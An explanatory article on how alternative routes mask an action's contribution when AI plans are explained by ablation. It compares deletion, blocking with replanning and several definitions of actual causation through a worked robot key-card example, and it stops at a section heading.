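# Masking in counterfactual ablation: when alternative routes hide what a decision contributes to a plan

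## How does ablation explain a plan, and how can a second route mislead it?

Counterfactual ablation explains a plan by taking part of it away and measuring what changes. For example, someone who wants to know why a robot's plan contains a particular action can remove or forbid that action. If the plan then fails or gets worse, the action mattered. Researchers run the same kind of test on search procedures and neural networks.

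The test can mislead when there is more than one way to reach the goal. If either of two actions would work, removing one changes little because the other still achieves the goal, so an explanation based on the test will wrongly show no dependency. This failure is called masking. It is different from input masking, which hides parts of the data a model receives, and from invalid-action masking in reinforcement learning, which keeps an agent from selecting forbidden moves.

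### Plans, policies and the value of the best plan

Automated planning is the part of AI concerned with working out a course of action from a model of the task. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025) define a planning task as a set of variables, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state gives every variable a value (the robot is at the dock, the door is locked). Each action has a precondition (the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out), an effect (the facts it makes true) and a non-negative cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order from the initial state to reach a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

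In Blocksworld, a standard example, a mechanical arm rearranges blocks on a table and can hold only one block at a time. If blocks A, B, C and D all stand on the table and the goal is to put B on A, the optimal plan has two actions: pick up B, then stack it on A. A plan that first stacks C on D also reaches the goal but takes two unnecessary actions.

Goals can also be met to different degrees. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) uses oversubscription planning, where each desirable fact has a utility and the planner collects as much utility as a cost limit allows. A simpler approach subtracts the costs from the reward, so that each plan has a single value. An ablation then matters to the extent that it lowers the value of the best available plan.

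A fixed sequence of actions suits a predictable world, but when actions can have more than one outcome, the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state it may reach. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward, and it replaces the best plan of the simpler case.

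A planning explanation is an account of why a plan or policy contains a given action. Baier, Keane and colleagues pointed out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that methods designed for single decisions do not readily supply one. Feature attribution, for example, scores the inputs of a neural network by their influence on its output. When a robot picks up a key card, feature attribution may reveal that the card's position in the camera image drove the choice. But it does not reveal how the card will help the robot later, which is usually what the person asking wants to know.

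### Deletion, and blocking with replanning

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. By far the most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan used some action rather than not using it. To answer such a question, we need to know what would have happened without the action. There are two ways to find out, and they can give very different results.

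Deletion removes the action from a fixed plan and runs the rest unchanged. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) formalizes this test by calling an action well-justified if removing it makes the plan incorrect. Its example is a plan for making tea: put a tea bag into a cup, boil water in a kettle and pour the water into the cup. If the water is already hot, the boiling step can be removed. Unnecessary steps like this are common in plans from planners that favor speed over plan quality. Salerno and colleagues report extreme cases in which half or slightly more of a planner's actions in a given domain were redundant.

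Blocking with replanning makes the action unavailable and lets the planner find its best remaining plan. Krarup and colleagues do this by rewriting the task and leaving the planner unchanged. They add the fact "this action has not been done" to both the initial state and the goal, and they make the action set that fact to false. Any plan that contains the action then fails to reach the goal, so the planner has to find one without it.

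In the running example, two robots in a warehouse, Tom and Jerry, must put two pallets on the right shelves. The original plan takes 20.003 time units. It includes a move by Tom from shelf 1 to shelf 2 that looks pointless, because Tom has already set up every shelf the job requires. When the move is blocked, the new plan takes 23.502 units. Comparing the two plans shows that the move cleared the way for Jerry to deliver the second pallet. Without it, Tom is standing at shelf 1, Jerry cannot get past, and Tom has to go back and fetch the pallet.

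Deleting the same move would have made the plan fail, because Jerry's remaining steps lead to a shelf that Tom still occupies and the second pallet never arrives. Blocking the move only causes a delay of about three and a half units. Both results are correct, but the tests measure different things. Deletion measures how much the rest of this particular plan relies on the action, which is what matters when nobody can change the plan. Del Toro and colleagues mention space operations, where command sequences must meet strict safety standards and operators may prefer to skip a task rather than upload an unverified sequence. Blocking measures how much worse off the planner would be without the option. It is better suited to explaining why the planner chose the action, since the planner was free to choose something else.

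A related method inserts an alternative instead of taking something away. *Explainable Planning* (2017), a position paper by Fox, Long and Magazzeni, proposes running the plan up to the point in question, inserting the action the user would have preferred, replanning from there and comparing the costs. The paper notes that the planner may simply undo the inserted action and return to its original plan. A planner that is free to replan will work around an intervention wherever it can. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies a version of the method to a driving task in which a user asks why the car decelerates early on instead of accelerating, and it adds a condition to the goal so that the user's action has to appear.

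The result of blocking also depends on the quality of the planner. Krarup and colleagues observe that planners commonly return one valid plan with no guarantee that it is the best. If the first plan was poor, a block may lead the planner to a better one, making the measured loss negative. This cannot happen with an optimal planner, because every plan that remains after the block was available before it. The worked example below assumes an optimal planner.

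### The but-for test

Deletion and blocking are both forms of the but-for test, which counts X as a cause of Y only if Y would not have happened without X. The test is best known from law. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employers who had allegedly dismissed employees for being homosexual or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the words "because of" in the anti-discrimination statute incorporate this test. The method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Protects LGBTQ and Transgender Employees Against Discrimination*.

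Ablation is enough to explain many plans, but Fink and Yang give two small plans for which it errs in opposite directions.

In the first plan, someone fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and puts it in a microwave. Skipping only the emptying breaks the plan, because one cannot fill a cup that is already full. Skipping only the second filling also breaks it, because the microwave step needs a full cup. Each of these two steps therefore passes the but-for test and looks necessary when deleted alone, but skipping both still produces hot water. The Blocksworld plan that stacks C on D has the same fault, since it fails if only one of its two extra actions is removed but works if both are.

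The second plan starts with a kettle of cold water. The cook heats the kettle on a stove, pours the water into a cup and puts the cup into a microwave. If the cook skips one heating step, the other still heats the water, so neither step passes the but-for test. If the cook skips both, the water stays cold. This effect is called masking. A route is a minimal set of actions that together suffice for the goal, and this plan contains two routes to a cup of hot water. One consists of heating the kettle on the stove and pouring, and the other of pouring and microwaving. Philosophers discuss such cases as overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

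Anyone who reads the kettle plan can see the backup, because the plan includes two heating steps. But when the planner replans after each block, the backup can be any option available to it, including one that isn't in the original plan.

### A key card, a lift and a service door

Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver to an office. It can take a key card, K, which lowers its total reward by 1. With the card it can deliver by the lift, L, for a reward of 10, or through the service door, D, for a reward of 9. Without the card it can only leave the parcel at reception, for a reward of 3. The best plan is to take the card and use the lift, which gives a total reward of 10 − 1 = 9.

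Let V(B) be the value of the best plan when the actions in the set B are unavailable. The loss from blocking B is 9 − V(B).

| Blocked | Best remaining plan | Value | Loss | Does the robot take the card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K, then L | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| L | K, then D | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| D | K, then L | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| L and D | Reception | 3 | 6 | No |
| K | Reception | 3 | 6 | No |

An obvious way to find out why the robot takes the card is to block the things the card might be for, one at a time, and see whether the robot still takes it. It does both times, because with the lift blocked it needs the card for the service door, and with the service door blocked it needs the card for the lift. An explanation built from these single blocks contains no reason for K. If we block L and D at once, which is a joint ablation, the robot leaves the card where it is and goes to reception.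 The choice of K has a disjunctive dependency, one that any of several alternatives satisfies, in this case L or D.

The losses are misleading in the same way. Blocking the lift loses 1 because the lift is worth 1 more than the door. This loss does not measure how much the robot gains by getting into the office. The two single losses add up to 1, but the joint loss is 6. The remaining 5 is an interaction term, the part of a joint effect that the smaller blocks do not account for.

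The better the door is, the more of the lift's contribution it hides. Call the door's reward *d* and keep everything else as before. With the lift blocked, the robot can get *d* − 1 through the door or 3 at reception, so the loss is 9 minus the larger of the two. At *d* = 10 the loss is 0 and the lift looks irrelevant. As *d* falls the loss grows, but for any *d* above 4 the robot still takes the card, so the card's purpose stays hidden. Below 4, the door's reward no longer justifies taking the card. Blocking the lift alone then produces the full loss of 6, and the robot goes to reception without the card. The loss varies across these cases even though the lift's role in the original plan is the same in all of them.

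Deletion gives different numbers. If L is deleted from the fixed plan, the robot pays 1 for the card and delivers nothing. The value drops from 9 to −1, a loss of 10, which is more than the whole plan was worth because the robot has still bought the card. If K is deleted instead, the robot spends nothing but cannot use the lift, so it delivers nothing and the loss is 9. D is not tested because it is not in the plan. Deletion therefore links the card to the lift, which is accurate for this plan. But a reader who learns that the robot took the card in order to use the lift will wrongly expect it to leave the card behind when the lift is out of order.

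*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) makes a more general criticism of local explanations, which compare a plan with an alternative that the user suggests. These comparisons can miss properties of the planning problem itself, so the paper proposes asking what would have to change in the problem to produce a different plan. The key card is a good example, because the reason for taking it lies in the building's layout, where one card opens two ways in. Comparing the best plan with the runner-up doesn't reveal this, because both plans use the card.

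### Shared enablers and interchangeable enablers

K is a shared enabler, an action that makes two or more alternative routes possible. Blocking K raises the plan's cost by 6, so in this form of masking the test measures the enabler's total importance correctly, but it does not show which routes the enabler serves. If the same building had no service door, the card would serve only the lift, but blocking K would still send the robot to reception and add 6. Telling the two buildings apart requires a separate test that blocks the lift, which adds 6 where the lift is the only way in and 1 where there is a second.

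When enablers are interchangeable, meaning that any one of these actions would do the same job, even the total disappears. Suppose a second card, K2, is as good as K and also costs 1. If either card alone is blocked, the robot takes the other and loses nothing. If K2 cost 1.5 instead, the robot would lose 0.5 when K was blocked, still far less than the 6 it loses when it can get neither card.

Zero is the right answer to the question of whether it matters which card the robot takes. But a person who asks why the robot took K probably wants to know whether it needed a card at all, and for that question zero is badly wrong. The 75 questions in the study by Krarup and colleagues had the form "why this action, rather than not this action?", which doesn't specify whether an equivalent action may replace the one removed.

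The second card does not affect deletion, because the robot's plan contains only one card and deleting it still results in a loss of 9. The kettle plan, by contrast, contained both heating steps. Deletion can miss a dependency only when the backup is already in the plan, but blocking with replanning can also miss one when the planner can find a backup outside the plan.

Both forms can occur together. With two cards and two entrances, the robot has four routes to the office. Blocking L causes a loss of 1, and blocking any other single action causes no loss. Blocking two actions at once does not always reveal a larger loss. If K and L are both unavailable, the robot takes the second card to the service door and still loses only 1. Only two of the six possible pairs produce the loss of 6: the two cards and the two entrances.

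## Is an action a cause if another would have done the job?

In the key-card example, neither entrance passes the but-for test as a cause of the robot's decision to take the card. The lift also fails the test as a cause of the delivery, even though the parcel went up in it, because without the lift the robot would have used the service door. Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the but-for test misses causes when there is a backup. Their attempts to repair it show what kinds of dependency a single ablation can miss.

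### Two operating causes, or one cause and a backup

In overdetermination, two causes occur together, and each is sufficient for the effect. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) gives the example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. If either soldier had not fired, the prisoner would still have died, so neither shot passes the but-for test.

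In preemption, one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, even though the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw.

David Lewis based his 1973 theory of causation on counterfactual dependence between events. Simple dependence is the same as the but-for test, which doesn't count either soldier or Suzy as a cause. Lewis therefore defined a cause as an event connected to its effect by a chain of dependences. This helps in some cases of preemption. Suppose the robot is already riding up in the lift and can no longer turn back to the service door. The delivery depends on the ride, and the ride depends on the robot's having entered the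 lift, so entering the lift is a cause. But the bottle example has no such chain. Dyrkolbotn (2017) points out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had thrown and her rock had not hit it. The chain doesn't help with the soldiers either, because the second bullet is fatal whatever happens to the first.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

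Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, a cause is "a necessary element of a set of antecedent actual conditions that was sufficient" for the outcome. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) quotes this definition. The set may contain only conditions that actually held. The cause must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the outcome.

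One example is a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted lake. Two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines, each discharge enough wastewater to overwhelm the treatment plant. If they start production together, each belongs to its own sufficient set, and both are causes of the village's loss of water. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, Sarmiento and colleagues count it alone as the cause, because its discharge took effect first.

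The test gives different results for the two things we might want to explain about the robot. To explain the delivery, we can list three actual conditions: the robot had the card, the lift worked and the robot rode it. Together these are enough for the parcel to reach the office, but the first two are not enough without the ride, so the ride is a cause. The robot never went through the service door, so no set of actual conditions includes a trip through it.

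A working lift is enough to make the card worth taking, and so is a working service door. Both were working, so the availability of each is a cause of the choice to take the card. Together they overdetermine that choice, whereas the lift preempts the door as a cause of the delivery.

The weight each of several causes deserves is a separate question. Wright leaves it to a later stage of the legal analysis, where policy considerations can reduce a party's responsibility.

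### Holding the backup fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the conditions under which it applies. They describe a situation with variables and equations. The table describes the robot's situation this way, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | The lift works | Given | 1 |
| E₂ | The service door works | Given | 1 |
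| K | The robot takes the card | E₁ or E₂ | 1 |
| L | The robot uses the lift | K and E₁ | 1 |
| D | The robot uses the door | K and E₂ and not L | 0 |
| O | The parcel reaches the office | L or D | 1 |

There are several versions of the definition. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, set out the latest, which Halpern published in 2015 and which goes by the name of the modified definition. A set of facts X is a cause of an outcome if:

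1. X and the outcome both hold.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change the values in X, the outcome no longer holds.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The witness consists of the variables in W, their actual values and the new values for X. If X has several members, each is part of the cause. When W is empty and X has one member, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

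To apply it to the delivery, we set L to 0. The equations then set D to 1, and the parcel still arrives. If we also hold D at its actual value of 0, the parcel does not arrive, so L is a cause of the delivery, with "the door is not used" held fixed in the witness. That the door works is not even part of a cause, because any set containing E₂ that meets the second condition has a smaller subset that also meets it.

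The two tests give such different losses for the lift because holding D fixed has the same effect as deletion, while blocking with replanning lets D change.

Holding D fixed makes no difference for the choice of the card, because K does not depend on D. Setting only E₁ or only E₂ to 0 leaves K at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it. The pair is therefore the cause, and each entrance is part of it. Liu and Belle describe a forest fire with the same structure, in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either would have been enough. The pair is also a minimal blocking set, which means that blocking all of its members changes the result but blocking only some of them does not.

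The original Halpern-Pearl definition is more permissive, because it lets us give other variables values they did not have. Andreas and Günther illustrate this with a case like that of the soldiers. If we suppose that the second soldier did not fire, the death depends on the first soldier's shot, so that shot is a cause by itself. Similarly, if we suppose that the service door is out of order, the choice of the card depends on the lift. Each entrance is then a cause by itself.

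Under both versions, the lift and the door each contributed to the choice. Naming the pair is more informative for explaining a plan, because it shows that the robot will leave the card behind only if both entrances are closed. An explanation that names each entrance as a separate cause has to add that the result holds only when the other is closed.

Andreas and Günther remove information from the model until it no longer determines whether the effect occurs, then check whether adding the cause brings the effect about, rather than imagining the cause absent. If we know nothing about either entrance and then learn that the lift works, we can infer that the robot takes the card. The same is true of the door. The procedure resembles a restoration test, which blocks many elements and then restores one.

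### Impossible situations and equivalent options

In the witness for the delivery, the robot has the card and the service door works, but the robot does not use the door when the lift fails. A robot that replans would never behave this way. Dyrkolbotn makes the same objection to the bottle example. In the usual model, Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the model's own equations rule out the situation that establishes Suzy as the cause. Sarmiento and colleagues quote Halpern conceding this point, and they prefer the NESS test because it uses only facts about what actually happened.

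The complaint is less serious for plans, because a robot that cannot revise its plan really would stand still if the lift failed. In that case, the witness describes what would happen if nobody repaired the plan.

The problem is harder when two options are equivalent. Suppose a railway switch sends a train along one of two tracks that lead to the same station. If we hold fixed that the other track is unused, the switch is a cause of the train's arrival, whichever way it is set. Andreas and Günther consider this result wrong and blame the strategy of testing for dependence under contingencies. Dyrkolbotn is inclined to accept it, because a tree might have fallen on the unused track.

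A robot with two equally good cards presents the same difficulty. If we hold fixed that the second card is not taken, taking the first card counts as a cause of the delivery, even though blocking the first card would make the plan no worse. Much of the disagreement disappears when the question specifies an alternative. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. Similarly, why the robot took the first card rather than the second is a different question from why it took a card at all.

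### Causes in a history of actions

The equations above represent everything as a variable and have no built-in way to represent actions, preconditions or the passage of time. Theories of action include all three, which makes them closer to planning.

*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) represents the world as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges carry the events that lead from one state to the next. A policy specifies which events occur in each state at each time, including states that the actual run never reached, so the model also determines what happens after an event is removed. Two events overdetermine an outcome if it occurs in the actual run and still occurs when either event is removed alone, but not when both are removed. Checking one pair takes four runs of the model, and checking every pair in a history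 of *n* events takes on the order of *n*² runs in the worst case. When more than two events overdetermine the outcome, the paper proposes removing the others first until the remaining two show this pattern.

The definition applies only to events whose removal leaves the other events at that step unchanged. If a robot must turn left whenever it cannot turn right, removing the right turn makes it turn left instead, so the definition does not apply. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that a policy that ranks the available options could handle such cases. A planner that replans needs such a ranking.

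In this paper, as in Wright's work, "overdetermination" also includes preemption. The paper divides overdetermination into six categories according to what happens to the second causal path.

| Category | What happens to the second path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | An event on the first path interrupts it | An assassin empties a traveller's canteen before the traveller can drink another assassin's poison |
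| Late preemption | The outcome itself interrupts it | A fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives |
| Synchronous duplicative | It finishes at the same time, through a different condition | Two switches on parallel wires close together |
| Asynchronous duplicative | It finishes later, through a different condition | The same switches close one after the other |
| Symmetric | It finishes at the same time, through the same condition | Two assassins pour lethal doses into one drink |
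| Trumping | It finishes later, through the same condition | Two bridges collapse in turn, and each blocks the river |

Small modelling choices can move a case from one category to another. In the bridge example, a boat has to stop. If it stops because the river is blocked, the case is one of trumping. If it stops because an obstacle is right in front of it, the case is one of late preemption, because the boat never reaches the second bridge.

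In the kettle plan from the previous section, the cook heats water on a stove and then in a microwave. This is a case of trumping if "the water is hot" is a single fact. But some formalisms do not allow an event to cause a fact that is already true, so in those the case is early preemption and only the stove counts as a cause.

The robot's choice of the card is just as sensitive. Suppose we add variables for a planner that first settles on an entrance and turns to the service door only if it has not settled on the lift. We can then hold fixed that the planner has not settled on the door, which makes the lift alone a cause of the choice and turns overdetermination into preemption. We would now explain that the robot took the card for the lift, which is misleading in the same way as the result of deletion. To avoid this, we should make the choice depend directly on which entrances are available,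 as it does in the equations above.

### Which action achieved the goal?

Another approach is to identify which actions in the history achieved the outcome. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski developed it in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about what holds after a sequence of actions. As Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) explain in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, the primary cause is the action that makes the outcome true, provided that no later action undoes the outcome. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible are indirect causes, and their connection to it resembles the causal links that some planners record between steps.

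For the delivery, using the lift is the primary cause and taking the card is an indirect one. The service door cannot mask either, because the method never removes anything. But the method assumes that actions happen one at a time, so it cannot represent two soldiers who fire at the same moment.

Liu and Belle offer a counterfactual alternative. They look for the shortest opening segment of the history where the outcome holds from the segment's end onward and would not have come about without the segment. When they remove a segment to test this, they also remove any later action that becomes impossible as a result.

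The two approaches differ on disjunctive goals, which any of several facts would satisfy. Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the goal is to hold at least one of them. Under Batusov and Soutchanski's definition, picking up C is the cause. Liu and Belle count both actions as causes, because the second would still have achieved the goal without the first. They acknowledge that some readers will find this counterintuitive, and note that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same answer if the model ignores the order of the two actions.

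The segment selected by Liu and Belle's definition always contains Batusov and Soutchanski's causes, but it can also contain actions that had nothing to do with the result. In one example the goal is to break C or D. C is fragile, and D becomes fragile only if the robot cools it. The robot picks up C and drops it, then picks up D, cools it and drops it. Liu and Belle's definition selects the first three actions as the cause. The third, picking up D, did not help to break C. The definition includes it because the robot could not have used the backup, cooling and dropping D, without it. The segment shows that there was a second route, but it is misleading as an account of how C broke.

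The 2022 paper by Sarmiento and colleagues describes another case where definitions of causation disagree about a disjunction. An electric circuit has three parallel switches, and current flows if the power is on and at least one switch is closed. The first switch is closed at the start. Someone opens it just as someone else closes the second. Later, the power comes on just as a third person closes the third switch. According to the paper, Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would make the initial closing of the first switch a cause of the current, because at least one switch has been closed ever since. Under the NESS definition, the causes are instead the closing of the second and third switches and the power coming on. This seems the better answer, since the first switch is open when the current flows.

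A record of the robot's actions is not enough to explain why it chose the card, because the service door is not in that record. To include the door, we have to model the options the planner considered as well as the actions it took.

### Does preemption need evidence?

Dyrkolbotn mainly objects that the Halpern-Pearl definitions can rule out a contributor as preempted without evidence that something blocked it. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved Bob. Under the modified definition, Julie is then a cause by herself, and the third condition excludes the larger set that includes Jane. But if the model allows Julie only half a dose or a full one, Bob survives only if we change what both women did, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Jane did the same thing in both models,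 and Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why her status should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

He proposes a principle of presumption, which applies to any factor that would pass the but-for test if we changed some of the recognized causes and held some other variables fixed. Such a factor should count as a cause unless a variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. We have evidence of this kind when Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and when the robot did not use the service door. Nothing comparable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's.

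The 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts Jane as a cause here, but Dyrkolbotn gives another case in which it also violates the principle. Jane gives Bob poison, and June and Julie each give him an antidote. Two doses of this antidote act like one dose of poison, and Bob dies. He would have lived if either June or Julie had not given him the antidote, so both are causes. Without Jane's poison, the two antidotes would still have killed him. Both versions of the definition exclude Jane as a cause, although she gave him a deadly dose and nothing blocked it.

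The objection depends on treating a cause as anything that contributed to the outcome. Someone who thinks a cause must make a difference may be content not to count Jane as a cause, especially if she gave only 1 percent of a lethal dose. Dyrkolbotn replies that few people would excuse her if she had given 99 percent, and that any line between 1 and 99 percent would be arbitrary.

For the key card, the principle and the modified definition agree that the lift is a cause of the delivery and that both entrances contributed to the choice. They can differ when rewards add up. Suppose taking a card reduces a robot's total reward by 4 but lets it deliver two parcels, one worth 5 and the other worth 3. The robot takes the card because 8 is more than 4. If we remove the small parcel, the robot still takes the card, but if we remove the large one, it does not. The modified definition therefore counts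 only the large parcel as a cause. Now suppose the model allows the large parcel's reward to fall to 3 but not to disappear. Neither this reduction nor removing the small parcel is enough on its own to make the robot leave the card, but the two together are. The modified definition then counts the pair as the cause, and the small parcel is part of it. In both models, the small parcel supplies 3 of the 8 units of reward.

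## How do existing plan explanations treat alternative routes?

Most methods for explaining plans are simpler than the definitions of causation above. Some look only at the actions in the plan, so they cannot find a route that the planner rejected. Others keep a list of the agent's options or have the planner generate a new plan. These can find a second route, but often only if the user asks the right question.

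### Causal links

A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true (the producer) to a later action that has that fact as a precondition (the consumer). No action between them may make the fact false. The initial state can stand in for the producer, and the goal for the consumer. Planning researchers first used causal links to build and check plans. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, describe several systems that now turn them into explanations of the form "the robot does A to achieve a fact that enables B".

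In the key-card plan, one link runs from taking the card to using the lift, through the fact that the robot has the card. Another runs from using the lift to the goal. Together, the links explain that the robot takes the card in order to use the lift. Deletion gave the same explanation, with the same fault. The service door is not in the plan, so no link leads to it.

Two actions in a plan can also produce the same fact. In an example by Lindner and Olz, a person orders coffee with water, and the robot's goal is to have served coffee, served water and served a drink. Serving the coffee also achieves "a drink was served", and so does serving the water. Two causal links therefore lead to that fact, and they don't show which action the robot meant as the drink. A rule such as "credit the first action" doesn't help, because the robot could just as well serve the water first.

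The usual procedure for extracting links from a finished plan credits one action with producing each fact, even when several do. For each precondition and each part of the goal, it searches backward through the plan and stops at the nearest action that produces the fact. If the robot serves the coffee and then the water, the procedure credits serving the water with providing the drink, and if the order is reversed, it credits serving the coffee.

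Lindner and Olz suggest saying neutrally that serving coffee and serving water both result in a served drink. They leave the underlying problem open because they think solving it requires background knowledge, such as the custom of serving a glass of water with coffee. They also mention a 2017 paper by Farrell and Ware on selecting causal links in overdetermined cases in narrative planning, where the planner works out the events of a story.

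Background knowledge may well be needed to determine which drink the person mainly wanted, but not to report a disjunctive dependency. If two links lead to the same part of the goal, the explanation can state that either action would have been enough for that part.

### Enablers and demanders

Lindner and Olz are more concerned with another weakness of causal links. Suppose a robot has to serve a coke and make sure there is coke in the fridge afterward. The fridge holds only one, so the robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. It can refill the fridge only when it is empty, which creates a causal link from serving to refilling. The standard explanation would be that the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge so that it can refill it.

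An enabler is a fact that makes a later action possible, and a demander is one that makes it necessary. The empty fridge is both. Lindner and Olz count a fact as a demander of an action if some selection of the plan's later actions would have reached the goal had the fact been false just before the action. If there had still been coke in the fridge, the robot could have skipped the refilling. A precondition that is not a demander is a proper enabler. The improved explanation is that serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, which requires the robot to refill it.

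The test also finds connections that causal links miss. Suppose a robot passes too close to a person and then apologizes, because its goal rules out uncompensated violations of personal space. An apology has no preconditions, so no causal link leads to it. Without the violation, though, the robot would not have needed to apologize, so the violation is a demander.

The test is also open to masking because it changes one fact at a time. Suppose the robot passes too close to two people and then apologizes to both at once, and the model records a separate violation for each. If either violation were removed, the robot would still have to apologize for the other, so neither is a demander. Neither is an enabler, since the apology has no preconditions. The method therefore finds nothing earlier in the plan to explain the apology.

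It also does not find the service door in the key-card example, because it removes actions from the plan but never adds any. It is slower than finding causal links, which a program can do in polynomial time. Deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For a three-step plan on a real robot, finding the causal links and putting them into words took 0.12 seconds.

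### Required links and required actions

An action can have a causal link and still be unnecessary, because another action supplies the same fact or the fact was already true. Such an action fails Fink and Yang's removal test. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) therefore uses a stricter notion, in which a causal link is required if no other action could have supplied the fact before it was needed.

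In the coffee example, the links to "coffee was served" and "water was served" are required, but the two links to "a drink was served" are not, because each action could replace the other. Limiting the explanation to required links removes the ambiguity, but it also leaves out any reason why a drink was served.

The paper mainly aims to extend the removal test to policies. Simply deleting an action from a policy would make every action look necessary, because the state would stay the same and the policy could not move on. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore look at complete runs. They define an action as required at a state if, for every run of the policy from that state to the goal, removing the action from the run's sequence leaves actions that cannot reach the goal, whatever their outcomes.

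To check whether an action is required, the method keeps two copies of every fact. The policy uses the first copy to choose its next action, and the second records what the actions have achieved. The action being tested changes only the first copy, so the policy continues as if the action had taken place, but later actions cannot use its effects. If no run can reach the goal under these conditions, the action is required. Like deletion, this test keeps the rest of the agent's behavior fixed.

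The main example is a policy for getting to the office that begins with an order for a dozen donuts. The baker supplies either maple-glazed or strawberry donuts. One security guard accepts maple-glazed donuts as a bribe, and another accepts strawberry donuts if they come with a cup of coffee. A bribed guard lets the driver use the executive parking spot, from which the executive elevator leads to the office. Every run fails without the donuts, so the order is required. Planning researchers call a fact that every solution must achieve a landmark. To explain the order, the method looks for the first landmark that depends on it, which here is that a security guard has been bribed.

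This handles one kind of disjunctive dependency well, because the explanation gives the purpose the two kinds of donuts share. It would also work for the key card if the robot's policy covered both entrances, for example because the robot learns only on arrival whether the lift is working. Removing the card would then break the runs that use the lift and those that use the door. But if the robot knows from the start that the lift works, its policy never leads through the door, so the test cannot show the card's use there.

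The definition is also strict in that an action necessary on only some runs is not required. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that a policy, like a plan, may reach the goal without containing any required actions. For example, if a plan announces a delivery by email and then by phone, neither action is required, since either message is enough.

They tested policies from one planner on five standard sets of problems. On average, 75 percent of choices were required in Exploding Blocksworld, 94 percent in Tireworld, 98 percent in Zenotravel, 99.8 percent in Elevator and 100 percent in Triangle Tireworld. They see the remaining choices as a sign that the planner could produce better policies. This conclusion may be premature, because a choice can fail the test if it is useless, if only some runs need it, or if another action in the policy does the same job. The percentages don't distinguish between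 these cases.

### Sets of actions that cannot all be left out

In *Which Actions Are Always Necessary in Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning?*, Zhang and Darwiche (2024) look for both necessary actions and necessary sets of actions. They start from the record of a successful run and ask what the agent could have left out if chance had gone differently. In one example, an agent drives from A to B, gets a flat tire, picks up a spare, changes the tire, and drives to C and then to E. All five actions were necessary on this run, but the first drive might not have damaged the tire, so only the three drives are always necessary.

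Their other example is a version of Blocksworld with hot blocks. A hot block may explode when the robot puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. After exploding, the block is cold and will not explode again. The robot is holding a hot block and must put it on the table without destroying the table. It puts the block on a second block, picks it up again, and puts it on a third, where it explodes. The robot then picks up the cold block and safely puts it on the table.

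One always-necessary set for this run contains the first two placements. At least one of them has to happen, because the block has to explode somewhere other than on the table. Another set contains only the final placement. Zhang and Darwiche find such sets by drawing a graph that connects each action to the later actions it could have helped, then looking for cuts, which are groups of connections whose removal separates the start from the goal. The smallest sets are minimal blocking sets for deletion, so this method can report an OR directly.

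A second run in the same paper shows a limitation. The robot performs the same actions in the same order, but the block explodes on the first placement, so putting it on the third block achieves nothing. Because the definition includes only actions that were necessary on the recorded run, it excludes the second placement and makes the first one always necessary. Yet the first run shows that the second placement, which is also in the recorded sequence, could have set off the explosion if the first placement had failed. Like the NESS test, the definition counts only the cause that took effect.

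In the key card example, the method finds that taking the card and using the lift are both always necessary. This is true of any run built from those two actions but, like the result of deletion, it doesn't account for the door.

### Forbidding an action and replanning

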